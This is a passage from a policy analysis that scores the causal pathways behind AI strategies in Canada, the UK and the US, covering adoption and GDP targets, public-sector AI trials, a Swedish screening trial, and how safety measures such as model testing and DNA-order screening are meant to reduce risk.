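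The government explains the next link, from trust to adoption, by saying that people and institutions "will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous or harmful". This simple mechanism earns a 2. But the government also calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints". A binding constraint is the one that currently holds a result back, so easing any other would achieve little. Fifteen pages later, the government gives a different diagnosis. It cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of firms without AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services, and calls this "a translation problem". A privacy law will not persuade these firms to adopt AI, because they see no use for it.

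The more recent figures support the second diagnosis. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which 40.0% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to them. Only 13.4% named cybersecurity or privacy concerns as a barrier, and 10.6% named cost. Trust seems to matter more to large employers, since 30.0% of businesses with at least 100 employees cited security or privacy. The share of businesses using AI also rose from 6.1% to 19.2% in the two years before the launch. Low public trust did not prevent that rise, although adoption might have risen faster if trust had been higher.

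### From 12% to 60%

Measured from the launch, the adoption target requires

(60 − 12) ÷ 8 = 6 percentage points a year.

The government compares its 12% baseline with the 14.5% of businesses that planned to use AI over the following year, according to Statistics Canada's *Business Conditions in Canada* (2025). That would be a rise of 2.5 points in a year, and adoption would have to grow at more than double that pace for eight years to reach the target. The target is also well above the rates the government quotes for small and medium-sized firms abroad, which are 18% in France, 26% in Germany and at most 42% in the Nordic countries.

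The plans turned out to be a poor forecast. A week after the launch, Statistics Canada published the 19.2% figure, up 7.0 points in a year. From there the target requires

(60 − 19.2) ÷ 8 = 5.1 percentage points a year,

which is slower than the growth businesses had just achieved before the strategy existed. If adoption kept rising by 7 points a year, it would reach about 75% in 2034. The government could then meet its target even if adoption slowed after the launch, and the figure alone would not show whether its programmes had helped.

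But recent growth may not last. If the 40% of businesses that call AI irrelevant keep that view, every other business would have to adopt it for the country to reach the 60% target. How hard the target is to reach therefore depends on whether those owners change their minds. An evaluator would want a forecast of adoption without the strategy, but the government doesn't give one.

In its list of outcomes, AI for All states that adoption will reach 60% "through boosting SMEs and business adoption supports" (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises). This adds only that support for adoption will raise adoption. The 60% target earns the link only a "yes" for indicators on the scoring sheet, though a reader can easily mistake such a precise figure for an explanation. The link's score of 2 comes from a later chapter, where the government explains that cost, a lack of expertise and uncertainty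 about where to start hold small firms back, and that financing and practical advice will deal with these problems.

The mechanism is reasonable for firms that get the help, but few will. *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026) reports that the Business Development Bank's $500 million programme should reach over 1,000 firms. The regional agencies offer between $125,000 and $5 million per project, so their new $500 million could pay for at most 4,000 projects. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, and the 48% that need to adopt AI come to around half a million. Together, the two programmes could directly reach about 1% of those firms.

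Some of the regional money will also go to companies that sell AI. *Ottawa expands AI support across the Prairies* (Kervin, 2026) describes the aims of the October expansion as supporting adoption in five sectors and helping Canadian AI companies find customers.

For everyone else, the government relies mainly on tax relief, the example of its own AI use, and an online tool that helps owners find uses for AI in their business. Tax relief can reach many firms, but a lower price doesn't help an owner who sees no use for the product. The online tool addresses that problem, so it may be the most important adoption measure in the strategy. The government gives no budget for it and no expected number of users.

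It also matters what counts as adoption. The 12% figure covers businesses that used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months. Elsewhere the government writes that about 8% of small and medium-sized firms have adopted AI and that nearly half of their owners have experimented with generative AI tools. The 8% and the 12% cannot share one set of definitions. The government counts 99% of businesses as micro, small or medium-sized, so if 8% of those used AI, the rate for all businesses could be at most

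0.99 × 8% + 1% ≈ 8.9%.

Hemmadi and Osman also quote a Business Development Bank figure that 30% of small and medium-sized firms use generative tools. By that looser definition, the government would already be halfway to its 60% target. Statistics Canada will start publishing new statistics on business use of AI in 2027, which makes it more urgent for the government to specify which series it will use to judge whether it has reached the target.

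### What a 3% rise in GDP means

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. The government promises to "support the unlocking of" a 3% increase, worth nearly $200 billion, and doesn't print the GDP figure behind the sum. If both numbers described the same year, GDP would have to be

$200 billion ÷ 0.03 ≈ $6.7 trillion.

Canada's GDP is roughly $3.2 trillion, and 3% of that is $96 billion. Even if GDP grew by 4% a year including inflation, it would not reach $6.7 trillion until the mid-2040s.

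The figures fit better if the $200 billion is a total over several years. Hemmadi and Osman report that it is cumulative by 2031, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also referred to the next five years in the launch announcement. The cumulative reading works if most of the gain arrives late. If GDP were higher by 0.6% in the first year, 1.2% in the second and so on up to 3% in the fifth, the gains would add up to 9% of one year's GDP, or about $290 billion. If the gain started more slowly, at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1.1%, 1.9% and then 3%, the total would be 6.6%, or about $210 billion.

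Readers cannot learn this from the strategy. Someone who takes the $200 billion as a yearly gain will think the promise is twice as large as it is. The summary page, the Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, makes this mistake more likely by leaving out both the 3% and any date. The strategy also includes an estimate that generative AI alone could add $187 billion *annually* by 2030, which adds to the confusion.

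How much of the 3% would the strategy itself cause? The government forecasts that wider use and sale of AI will raise labour productivity, the output per hour of work, by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". It deserves credit for this, because a forecast without the policy is a rough counterfactual. Over the eight years to 2034, the forecast compounds to

1.003⁸ − 1 ≈ 2.4% at the low end and 1.011⁸ − 1 ≈ 9.1% at the high end.

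Over the five years to 2031, the government expects productivity to grow by a total of 1.5% to 5.6%. If hours worked stay the same, GDP rises by the same percentages. The promised 3% is therefore within the range the government expects anyway, and productivity growth of 0.6% a year would be enough to produce it by 2031.

The phrase "support the unlocking of" could mean either that the 3% is the total effect of AI or that it comes on top of the forecast. The Prime Minister's announcement suggests the second, because it calls the $200 billion "additional". In that case, the strategy would have to add about 0.6 points to productivity growth every year for five years. That would triple AI's contribution if it would otherwise have been 0.3%, and raise it by more than half if it would have been 1.1%. It would also mean about $87 of extra GDP for every dollar of the $2.3 billion, though private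 investment would presumably produce some of that GDP. If the 3% is instead the total effect of AI, the strategy contributes about half of it at the low end of the forecast and nothing if the forecast is above 0.6% a year.

The adoption target gives another way to test the size of the promise. On a straight line from 12% to 60%, adoption would reach 42% in 2031, which is 30 points above the baseline. If the new users were of average size and produced the whole gain, each would have to raise its output by

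3% ÷ 0.30 = 10%.

Sales by AI companies and further gains at firms that already use AI would lower that figure. It would be higher if the new users were mostly small businesses, because a hairdresser and a bank count equally in the adoption rate.

The government explains this link by saying that AI takes over repetitive tasks, supports better decisions and frees workers for more valuable work. Its evidence includes an OECD survey in which 80% of workers said that AI had improved their performance, and a Quebec company, Maya HTT, whose industrial systems raised production line throughput by an average of 17%. The survey answers don't measure output, and one supplier's results can't support a claim about the whole economy, so the link stays at 2. The government names a source for most of the strategy's figures on current conditions, such as Statistics Canada for business adoption or KPMG and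 the University of Melbourne for trust. It names none for its forecasts of productivity, GDP and jobs, so nobody outside the government can check the models behind them.

The best causal explanation in the strategy concerns a single hospital. At St. Michael's in Toronto, software called CHARTWatch monitors patients' vital signs and warns staff hours before a patient's condition worsens, so they can start treatment earlier or move the patient to intensive care. The government cites a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that found unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned the system on. This passage would score 3 if it included a sentence about its assumptions, for instance that enough staff are free to respond to the warnings. But it is only a boxed case study, and none of the funded actions is specifically about bringing CHARTWatch to other hospitals.

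### The 250,000 jobs

The strategy lists "up to 250,000 new jobs through the adoption of AI" among its outcomes. Ten pages later the figure is "over 250,000 new AI-relevant jobs", which turns the maximum into a minimum. The government says the forecast depends on training for workers and support for employers, but it doesn't explain which firms would hire or why. Judged on the strategy alone, the link between AI adoption and new jobs scores 1.

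The missing mechanism appears in a companion document, the transcript of the launch speech, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). In the speech's account, firms that adopt AI will hire people to run it. Carney describes a farmer who needs a manager with AI expertise to plan planting and watering, and a factory owner who needs a specialist to organise data from the machines. The speech covers the same promise as the strategy and dates from the same day, so it counts, and the second score is 2.

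The companion documents also differ from the strategy on what creates the jobs. In the strategy, it is adoption. In the Prime Minister's announcement, $200 billion of growth will create them. In the speech, Carney says the growth "could lead to" the jobs and increase adoption, which, read literally, reverses the main chain. This may just be loose drafting, but an evaluator needs to know the order because jobs that come from adoption should appear soon after firms install AI, whereas jobs from growth should appear only once firms sell more.

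So far few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025), 89.4% of businesses that used AI reported no change in their number of employees, 4.3% reported an increase and 6.3% a decrease. A year earlier, increases had been more common than decreases, at 8.8% against 6.3%. These figures are shares of firms, not jobs, so heavy hiring at a few companies could outweigh small cuts at many. The 2026 survey offers some support for Carney's mechanism, but mainly in large firms, while the adoption programmes focus on smaller ones. Among businesses using AI, 32.8% of those with at least 100 employees had hired people with AI skills, compared with 8.2% of those with one to four.

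The government counts 150,000 jobs directly associated with AI. Adding 250,000 of the same kind would bring the total to 400,000, which requires growth of about 22% a year for five years. If "AI-relevant" instead covers any new job in which someone uses AI, the target could be much easier to reach, because more ordinary new jobs would qualify as AI use spreads. The strategy has no definition that settles which jobs count.

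The strategy also does not mention jobs that AI might eliminate. Officials at the launch briefing did not answer repeated questions about losses, Global News reports, and the department later said that there was little evidence of losses so far and "high uncertainty on the net potential impact". The 250,000 figure therefore probably counts jobs gained without subtracting jobs lost. This omission is more serious because the government expects the promised GDP growth to come from labour productivity. A firm whose workers each produce more needs fewer of them for the same output, so its workforce grows only if its sales grow faster than its productivity. The strategy does not explain why sales would grow that fast.

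### Keeping the benefits in Canada

Under the heading of sovereignty, the government wants Canadian AI companies to grow at home instead of moving to the United States. It will buy their products, which gives them "the revenue and validation they need" to sell abroad. Its new growth fund may also take shares in them so that the public receives part of the profits. This is a clear mechanism and scores 2.

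The strategy relies on an unstated assumption that federal departments will buy. Hemmadi and Osman report that Ottawa gutted its last programme for purchasing from innovative companies in February 2024, after departments consistently failed to meet their spending obligations. They also report that the existing fund for computing power has more applicants than it can serve, yet has awarded only $66 million of its $300 million, to 44 companies. The government plans to add $700 million, but a larger budget won't solve the problem if the obstacle is slow approvals.

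The only link to score 0 concerns who gains. The government defines shared prosperity partly as "productivity gains that flow into paychecks, not just profits". Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said in an interview with Soltys that the "for all" in the title matters, and compared the strategy to rural broadband and to giving every schoolchild a pencil. Those comparisons explain why everyone should have access to AI, but not why employers would pay staff more when they become more productive. Pay might rise because workers with new skills could threaten to leave for a competitor, or because unions could bargain for a share of the gains. Unions and employers will meet in the sector-specific Workforce Alliances that the strategy creates, but the Alliances' tasks are to identify skills gaps, coordinate the supply of trained workers and align investment, and none of these tasks covers wages.

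## Testing the promised economic and public-service benefits

Canada's government gives no source for its forecast of 3% more GDP. British ministers named a source for their growth figure, so a reader can trace it to an economic model and see what the economists had to assume about adoption.

### The source of a British growth figure

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who wrote it at ministers' request. In a press release on the day of publication, the government cited the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for the claim that AI can raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced", and valued the gains at up to £47 billion a year on average.

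The £47 billion seems to be the amount by which the gain grows each year. The UK's GDP is about £2.9 trillion, and an extra 1.5% a year compounds to 16%, or roughly £465 billion, by the tenth year. A tenth of that is close to £47 billion. A reader who takes £47 billion as the yearly benefit will therefore badly underestimate the promise.

The 1.5 points match the top of a range that the IMF published in April 2024, in a box by the economist Marina Tavares in its *World Economic Outlook*. Tavares used a model of the UK economy to compare output before and after AI has spread. In one scenario AI mainly helps workers whose jobs it complements, and output rises by almost 10%. In the other it also makes the whole economy more productive, and output rises by 16%. Tavares expected most of the gain within the first decade. Spread over ten years, the larger figure gives

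1.16^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 1.5% a year,

and a gain of just under 10% gives 0.9%, the bottom of the range.

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) sets out a later version of the model in full. In the paper's main version, firms use AI for every task it can do, because the model treats AI as cheaper than labour. The economists could not know how many tasks that would be, so they assumed that AI would raise the capital share by as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014, also over 34 years. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of machines, software and other capital. The most favourable scenario in the main version adds 12.2% to output, or about 0.3% a year. The yearly figure depends heavily on how fast firms adopt AI, which the model takes as given.

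The Action Plan is itself meant to bring about adoption, so the IMF's figure describes what the UK might gain if the plan achieved its main aim. It is not evidence that the plan would achieve that aim. Ministers acknowledged part of this in an April 2025 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which said the exact impact "hinges on the wider development and adoption of AI".

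### Which actions lead to the figure

The 1.5-point figure does not appear in any of the 50 recommendations. Clifford instead cites £400 billion of extra output by 2030, from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. That figure introduces three recommendations for getting private firms to adopt AI: use the government's Industrial Strategy, appoint "AI Sector Champions" in key industries, and work through local intermediaries and trade bodies. Clifford does not estimate how much any of the three would contribute. The UK government answered the recommendations in a table with columns for its response and the delivery date, but none for the expected gain.

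The link from adoption to £400 billion scores 1 on the scoring sheet used for Canada, because Clifford says only that AI would enhance "innovation and productivity in the workplace". The plan scores 2 on regulation, because Clifford argues that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, which is a mechanism.

By November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, ministers were instead citing an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, worth £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. The same range appears in the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* of June 2026. If both sums are yearly amounts, the new maximum is about a third of Clifford's £400 billion. Ministers could replace the figure without changing any actions because nobody had calculated it from those actions. The government has since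 commissioned a review of the evidence, *Impact of tech diffusion on growth and productivity*, with an emphasis on the mechanisms behind any effect.

*Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, an IMF paper by Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), gives an example of a closer connection between AI deployment and economic benefits. Firms in its model compare the cost of AI with the wages of the people who now do each task. Without new AI policies, output in the model is about 8% higher after ten years. Halving regulatory uncertainty would add 1.7 percentage points, and halving the wage premium for AI specialists would add 1.6. Doing both would raise the total gain by two thirds.

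The calculation leaves out the first part of the pathway, though. Bellon and colleagues do not show which law would halve the uncertainty, and they assume the government has already fixed planning delays, energy costs and a shortage of finance for growing firms. Halving the specialists' pay premium would require about 43% more specialists by the tenth year. The historical benchmark is also questionable. They assume AI will raise the capital share by about 10 points, in line with the rise from 1980 to 2014, but Rockall and colleagues put that rise at 5.5 points.

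### Acemoglu's formula

A simpler calculation helps to explain why estimates differ so much. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital cannot explain:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

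If AI cuts costs by 10% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the country can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources. Economists call the underlying result Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu's numbers for the United States over ten years were:

1. AI can help with tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, so the share affected is 0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 4.6%.
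3. Where firms use AI, they save 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 14.4%.
4. The gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total estimate to 0.53%, arguing that later tasks would be harder for AI than those in early experiments.

These inputs are now out of date. The 27% is an average from experiments with early assistants for writing and customer service, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The formula is still useful because anyone with a higher estimate has to say which input is higher.

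*AI Economics* (2026) applies Acemoglu's formula to an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic estimated a gain in US labour productivity of 1.8 percentage points a year, based on conversations in which Claude appeared to cut the time for a task by about 80%. *AI Economics* attributes the entire gap between this estimate and Acemoglu's to the gain per task. But using 80% in the formula and changing nothing else only triples Acemoglu's result. The table shows the gain in TFP over ten years when the share of suitable tasks changes as well.

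| | AI saves 27% of labour costs | AI saves 80% of labour costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use AI for 23% of suitable tasks | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Firms use AI for all suitable tasks | 2.9% | 8.5% |

Firms also have to use AI for almost everything it can do to get close to Anthropic's figure. Anthropic assumed that AI would spread through the whole economy within ten years. Better AI moves a country from the left column to the right, while most measures in a national strategy are meant to move it from the top row to the bottom. A strategy that quotes a figure from the bottom right therefore needs to explain how the country will get from the top row to the bottom.

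*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on an online forum, objects that the formula counts savings on existing tasks but omits the most important channels, such as faster research. It argues that productivity growth could double if AI let more fields make advances by using large amounts of computing power. Bellon and colleagues also warn that current estimates may be too low because AI could speed up innovation. This is a serious objection to treating 0.66% as a ceiling, but it doesn't support the Action Plan's figure. Growth from new discoveries would have to come through laboratories and new products, and the IMF's model includes neither.

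### Forecasts and measured growth

Across the studies that Bellon and colleagues review, AI's estimated effect on total factor productivity over a decade ranges from below 1% to 35%. Estimates for the UK are closer together. The table gives the extra growth in output per worker, and the totals assume that this extra growth continues for ten years.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Total after ten years |
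|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | 0.9 to 1.5% | 9 to 16% |
| OECD, as cited by ministers | 0.4 to 1.3% | 4 to 14% |
| Bellon and colleagues, 2026 | 0.8% | 8% |

A fourth estimate, in BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*, has the largest headline total but one of the lower growth rates, at 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The £1 trillion is the sum of a decade of gains. BCG's model separates firms that give staff off-the-shelf tools from firms that build AI into how they work, and its scenarios test different assumptions about how much AI raises productivity where firms use it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds to Acemoglu's framework an adoption timeline based on how quickly comparable technologies spread.

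The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) calculates that UK productivity rose by 3.8% between 2019 and the end of 2025, using a measure based on payroll tax records. Including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves raises the figure to 4.3%, but that rent has little to do with how well people work. Growth of 3.8% over six years is about 0.6% a year, so the forecast extra 1.5 percentage points a year would more than triple it.

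British firms' use of AI almost doubled between 2023 and 2025 without an obvious jump in productivity, according to Bellon and colleagues. The forecasts could still be right, because many firms may use AI only for minor tasks and new technology often takes years to raise productivity. A future rise in productivity would not confirm the forecasts, since it could have other causes. City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* reports that economists already disagree about whether AI is behind recent gains. National figures alone cannot show whether AI is producing the promised benefits, but evaluators can get closer to an answer within a single public service.

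### From a licence to a better service

The promise for public services usually runs through staff time. A department buys an AI assistant, and its staff use it to finish some tasks sooner. They then spend the time on something more valuable, and the public gets a better service or the department spends less:

tool supplied → tool used → minutes saved → time redeployed → service improved or money saved.

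Clifford writes that assistants can free "up to 20% of an employee's time". He cites interviews with business leaders in August 2024. For someone who works 7.4 hours a day, 20% is 89 minutes.

In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside ordinary office software, with 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their time. Ministers presented this as nearly two working weeks a year for each person, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. The trial measured only time saved, and it relied on users' own estimates. People who like a tool may overestimate what it saves them, or forget the time they spend checking its work.

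The Department for Business and Trade studied Copilot more closely in the same months. It gave out 1,000 licences, asked staff to keep diaries, and watched people do set tasks with and without the tool. Those with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides faster but worse, and they analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and made more mistakes. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, but they had collected little data on that question.

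An earlier Australian trial went further by providing evidence about whether staff redeployed their time, although this again came only from the users themselves. About 7,600 public servants used Copilot in the first half of 2024, and 40% of those who answered a survey said they had moved time to more valuable work, such as mentoring and engaging with staff. None of the three trials measured whether members of the public got faster or better decisions.

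All three used the AI of 2024, and a current model might well handle the spreadsheets. Better software would not by itself fill the gap at the end of the chain. Suppose a department buys 1,000 licences, 60% of the staff use them regularly, each user saves 30 minutes a day, and half of that time goes to useful work:

1,000 × 0.6 × 30 × 0.5 = 9,000 minutes, or 150 hours a day.

That equals about 20 full-time posts. A business case that multiplied 1,000 licences by 30 minutes would claim 68.

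Even the 20 posts are only a calculation, because the time is spread over 600 people, half an hour each. A caseworker with a backlog can use the half hour to deal with another case. A policy adviser may use it to write a longer briefing, which takes longer to read. The department saves money only if it employs fewer people or buys less.

The largest British claim about public services has the same problem. In September 2025 a minister cited the government's review of its own technology, which estimated savings of £45 billion a year, according to Parallel Parliament. That figure covers better technology and processes in general, including AI. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs that the savings would be very hard to achieve without "pretty meaningful headcount reductions" or lower capital spending, Fudzilla reports. In July 2024 the IMF had called the savings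 from AI and digital investment in the public sector "difficult to quantify at this time".

Productivity estimates matter even when they are weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions and to reshape plans for thousands of jobs (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

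### What French inspectors found

A joint study by the French government inspectorates for finance, public administration and social affairs found that some public services improved after adopting AI (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*, April 2026). On Services publics +, a platform where people comment on public services, officials who used AI to search documents cut the average reply time from 19 days to 3, and users became more satisfied. In the town of Plaisir, the share of phone calls that went unanswered fell from 55% to 8% after the town hall introduced a conversational AI agent.

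These are before-and-after comparisons, so new staff or a reorganisation may account for part of the change. But a general trend alone is unlikely to explain a five-sixths cut in waiting times. Both services also had people waiting for an answer, so staff could use any time saved to answer them.

Other cases offer less evidence of the promised benefits. The legal department of the economic ministries halved the time it spends searching for documents, but this result only covers time saved. The state purchasing department has only a forecast that AI will save buyers more than 60% of the time they spend finding suppliers.

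Letier and colleagues also estimated how many public employees have jobs that AI could affect. About one in five is noticeably exposed and one in seven significantly so, mostly in administrative and support work. They warn that exposure does not indicate how much productivity will rise. Like Acemoglu's 19.9% exposure figure, their estimate does not account for how many tasks are worth changing or how much each change would save.

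Public employees can start using AI before their employers provide it. Up to 40% of French public employees may already use AI tools that their employers have not approved, according to a survey of local government. This use shows demand but puts confidential data at risk, so the inspectors want every public employee to have a secure general-purpose assistant.

Their conditions for success mostly concern the later links. Organisations should start from the work staff do and design specialised tools with them, or their projects will end up in a "graveyard of proofs of concept". Senior managers should lead the change, because a digital department can install software but cannot redesign another department's work. Staff need training, unions need a say, and the data have to be good enough to use. Public bodies should also share computing infrastructure instead of each building their own.

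Letier and colleagues warn that the costs of AI projects are hard to estimate and often higher than planned, and that the French state's standard method for valuing digital projects ignores indirect costs and the way AI systems change over their lifetime. They recommend that project teams plan how to measure costs and effects when they design a tool, and let the public help judge the gains. A ministry that did this would have the baseline that most of the trials of office assistants lacked.

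### Breast cancer screening, tested in a trial

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a much better test of part of a pathway. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most images then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk scores went to two.

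Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44%. Random assignment makes the standard group a good estimate of what would have happened without AI, and none of the office trials had a comparison this strong.

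The detection figure needs some care. Researchers count a cancer as missed if doctors diagnose it between one screening and the next, and they call it an interval cancer. In the AI group radiologists found 338 cancers and 82 appeared later. In the standard group they found 262, and 93 appeared later. The two rates are therefore

338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5% and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%.

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its rate would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a small part from fewer appearing afterwards.

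Interval cancers fell by 12%, which is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer to about 18% more. The researchers designed this part of the trial to check that AI-supported screening was no worse. The trial showed this, but it did not show that women were less likely to have a cancer that screening missed.

The distinction matters for the rest of the pathway, where earlier detection should lead to milder treatment and fewer deaths. Some of the additional cancers would have become dangerous, and finding them early could save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Telling the two apart takes years of tracking outcomes such as how many women have advanced cancer at later screenings and how many die of it.

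The trial also did not show what hospitals do with the time radiologists save. A 44% cut in reading could shorten waiting lists for other scans, but only if managers reassign the hours. AI can save much less reading in countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. A health ministry could use the Swedish trial to support a score of 3 for the link from AI to detection. It would need other evidence for the links from detection to survival and from workload to waiting times. The UK government reports that AI now assists with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, but this shows only that the tool is used, which is an earlier step in the chain.

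### Whether organisations or capabilities set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to doubt that the office trials would have reached the end of the chain even with the AI of 2026. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. Much public work is open-ended. For example, nobody can check whether a briefing led a minister to a better decision as quickly as a computer can check a mathematical proof.

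The evidence from offices fits this view. Thousands of civil servants had the same tool but no plan for the time it saved. The best French results came from services with a clear queue to work through. British policy also tends to reflect this view. A government witness told the UK Parliament in oral evidence that "the bulk of our focus" had been on adoption and diffusion.

Those who expect capability to matter more can reply that these trials tested assistants, which save a few minutes at a time but leave each job as it was. An AI system that handles whole cases would free whole posts, so managers would not have to combine scattered half hours. New firms could also build around such systems and take customers from older firms that failed to adapt. The forum reply to Acemoglu adds that AI could speed up research, which could raise growth even if most offices changed slowly. The Swedish trial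 also gives this view some support, because the software improved detection without a large reorganisation. But few public services resemble screening, which was already a standard process with one clear question per image.

If capability matters most, an office that only replaces its old model with a better one should benefit more than before, whereas if organisation matters most, offices with the same model should keep getting very different results. A government could test these two views by repeating the 2024 trials with current models and asking a randomly chosen half of the teams to also redesign their work.

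Bellon and colleagues' model suggests that rapid progress in AI makes the slow work of changing organisations more urgent. In the model, as AI gets cheaper, more firms want it and compete for the same specialists, whose pay adds about 15% to the cost of adoption in the fifth year and almost 30% in the tenth. Uncertainty about regulation also holds firms back more once price no longer does. Subsidies for buying AI therefore lose much of their value over the decade, while clearer rules and more trained people become more important.

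## Testing the promised reductions in risk

Canada's government presents its AI safeguards mainly as a way to win public trust. Most safety policies aim more directly at making some harm less likely. Such a promise depends on two causal pathways, one by which AI leads to the harm and one by which the government's measure reduces it.

### Two pathways in one promise

Suppose a government sets up an institute to test new AI models, hoping to lower the risk of a biological attack. The pathway to the harm might be:

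attacker asks a model for help → model gives useful laboratory advice → attacker makes a pathogen → attacker releases it → people die.

The pathway from the measure might be:

institute tests the model → tests reveal the danger → developer adds safeguards or delays the release → attacker gets no useful advice.

However good its tests are, the institute can prevent attacks only if attackers can learn things from models that they couldn't find in a textbook, and if the developer acts on the results. Each pathway therefore needs its own score, from 0 to 3, on the scoring sheet used for Canada.

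A test of the first pathway should compare what people can do with AI to what they could do with a textbook. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, advises policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines.

A promised benefit needs every link to hold, whereas a safety measure has to break only one link in the pathway to the harm. Say each of the four links in the attack has a 50% chance of holding, so that an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A safeguard that halves the chance of getting useful advice also halves the total, to about 3%. But if half of the people it blocks get the same advice from another model, the total is

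0.375 × 0.5³ ≈ 4.7%,

and the safeguard has removed only a quarter of the risk. A plan that covers one country's developers therefore has to consider models from elsewhere.

Outcome data will rarely show whether a measure meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe worked. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If a policy halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 95%. Someone who began with even odds that the policy worked would be only 51% confident in it after five years without a catastrophe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before the one that destroyed it. Nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

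The evidence has to come from the earlier links instead. Bommasani and colleagues recommend historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. That prediction is reliable because physicists understand the mechanism very well, but few of the mechanisms by which AI might cause a catastrophe are as well understood.

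### Safety measures in the American and Chinese plans

A safety measure works only if someone acts differently because of it, so it helps to ask who will act, what information they will have, and who has the power to stop or change a deployment.

The US government published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its official summary, the White House's *AI Action Plan*, includes evaluating frontier models (the most capable AI models) for national security risks and investing in biosecurity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is mainly responsible for the testing, in partnership with developers. The plan names dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it doesn't say what should happen after a worrying result. A developer might delay a release voluntarily, but the plan gives CAISI no power to require it, so the link from a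 bad test result to a changed deployment scores 0. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the government needs "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against weapons risks. The plan calls for agencies to recruit AI experts, which addresses the first two needs but not the authorities.

A second measure is research on interpretability, which aims to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, and on ways to control models and make them more robust. Curl's index of the plan's actions by agency lists DARPA, the military research agency, as the lead. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the stated reason for the research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. One result of success would therefore be wider use of AI, which could raise some risks while lowering others. The plan doesn't explain how the findings would reach the companies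 that build the models.

The biosecurity measure has a much clearer mechanism. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. These suppliers see the requested sequence and the buyer's identity, and can refuse a suspicious order. The plan also calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. The measure scores 2. It would work whichever AI model an attacker had used, because the screening happens when they order the DNA. However, the requirement wouldn't cover a buyer without federal funding, who could look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

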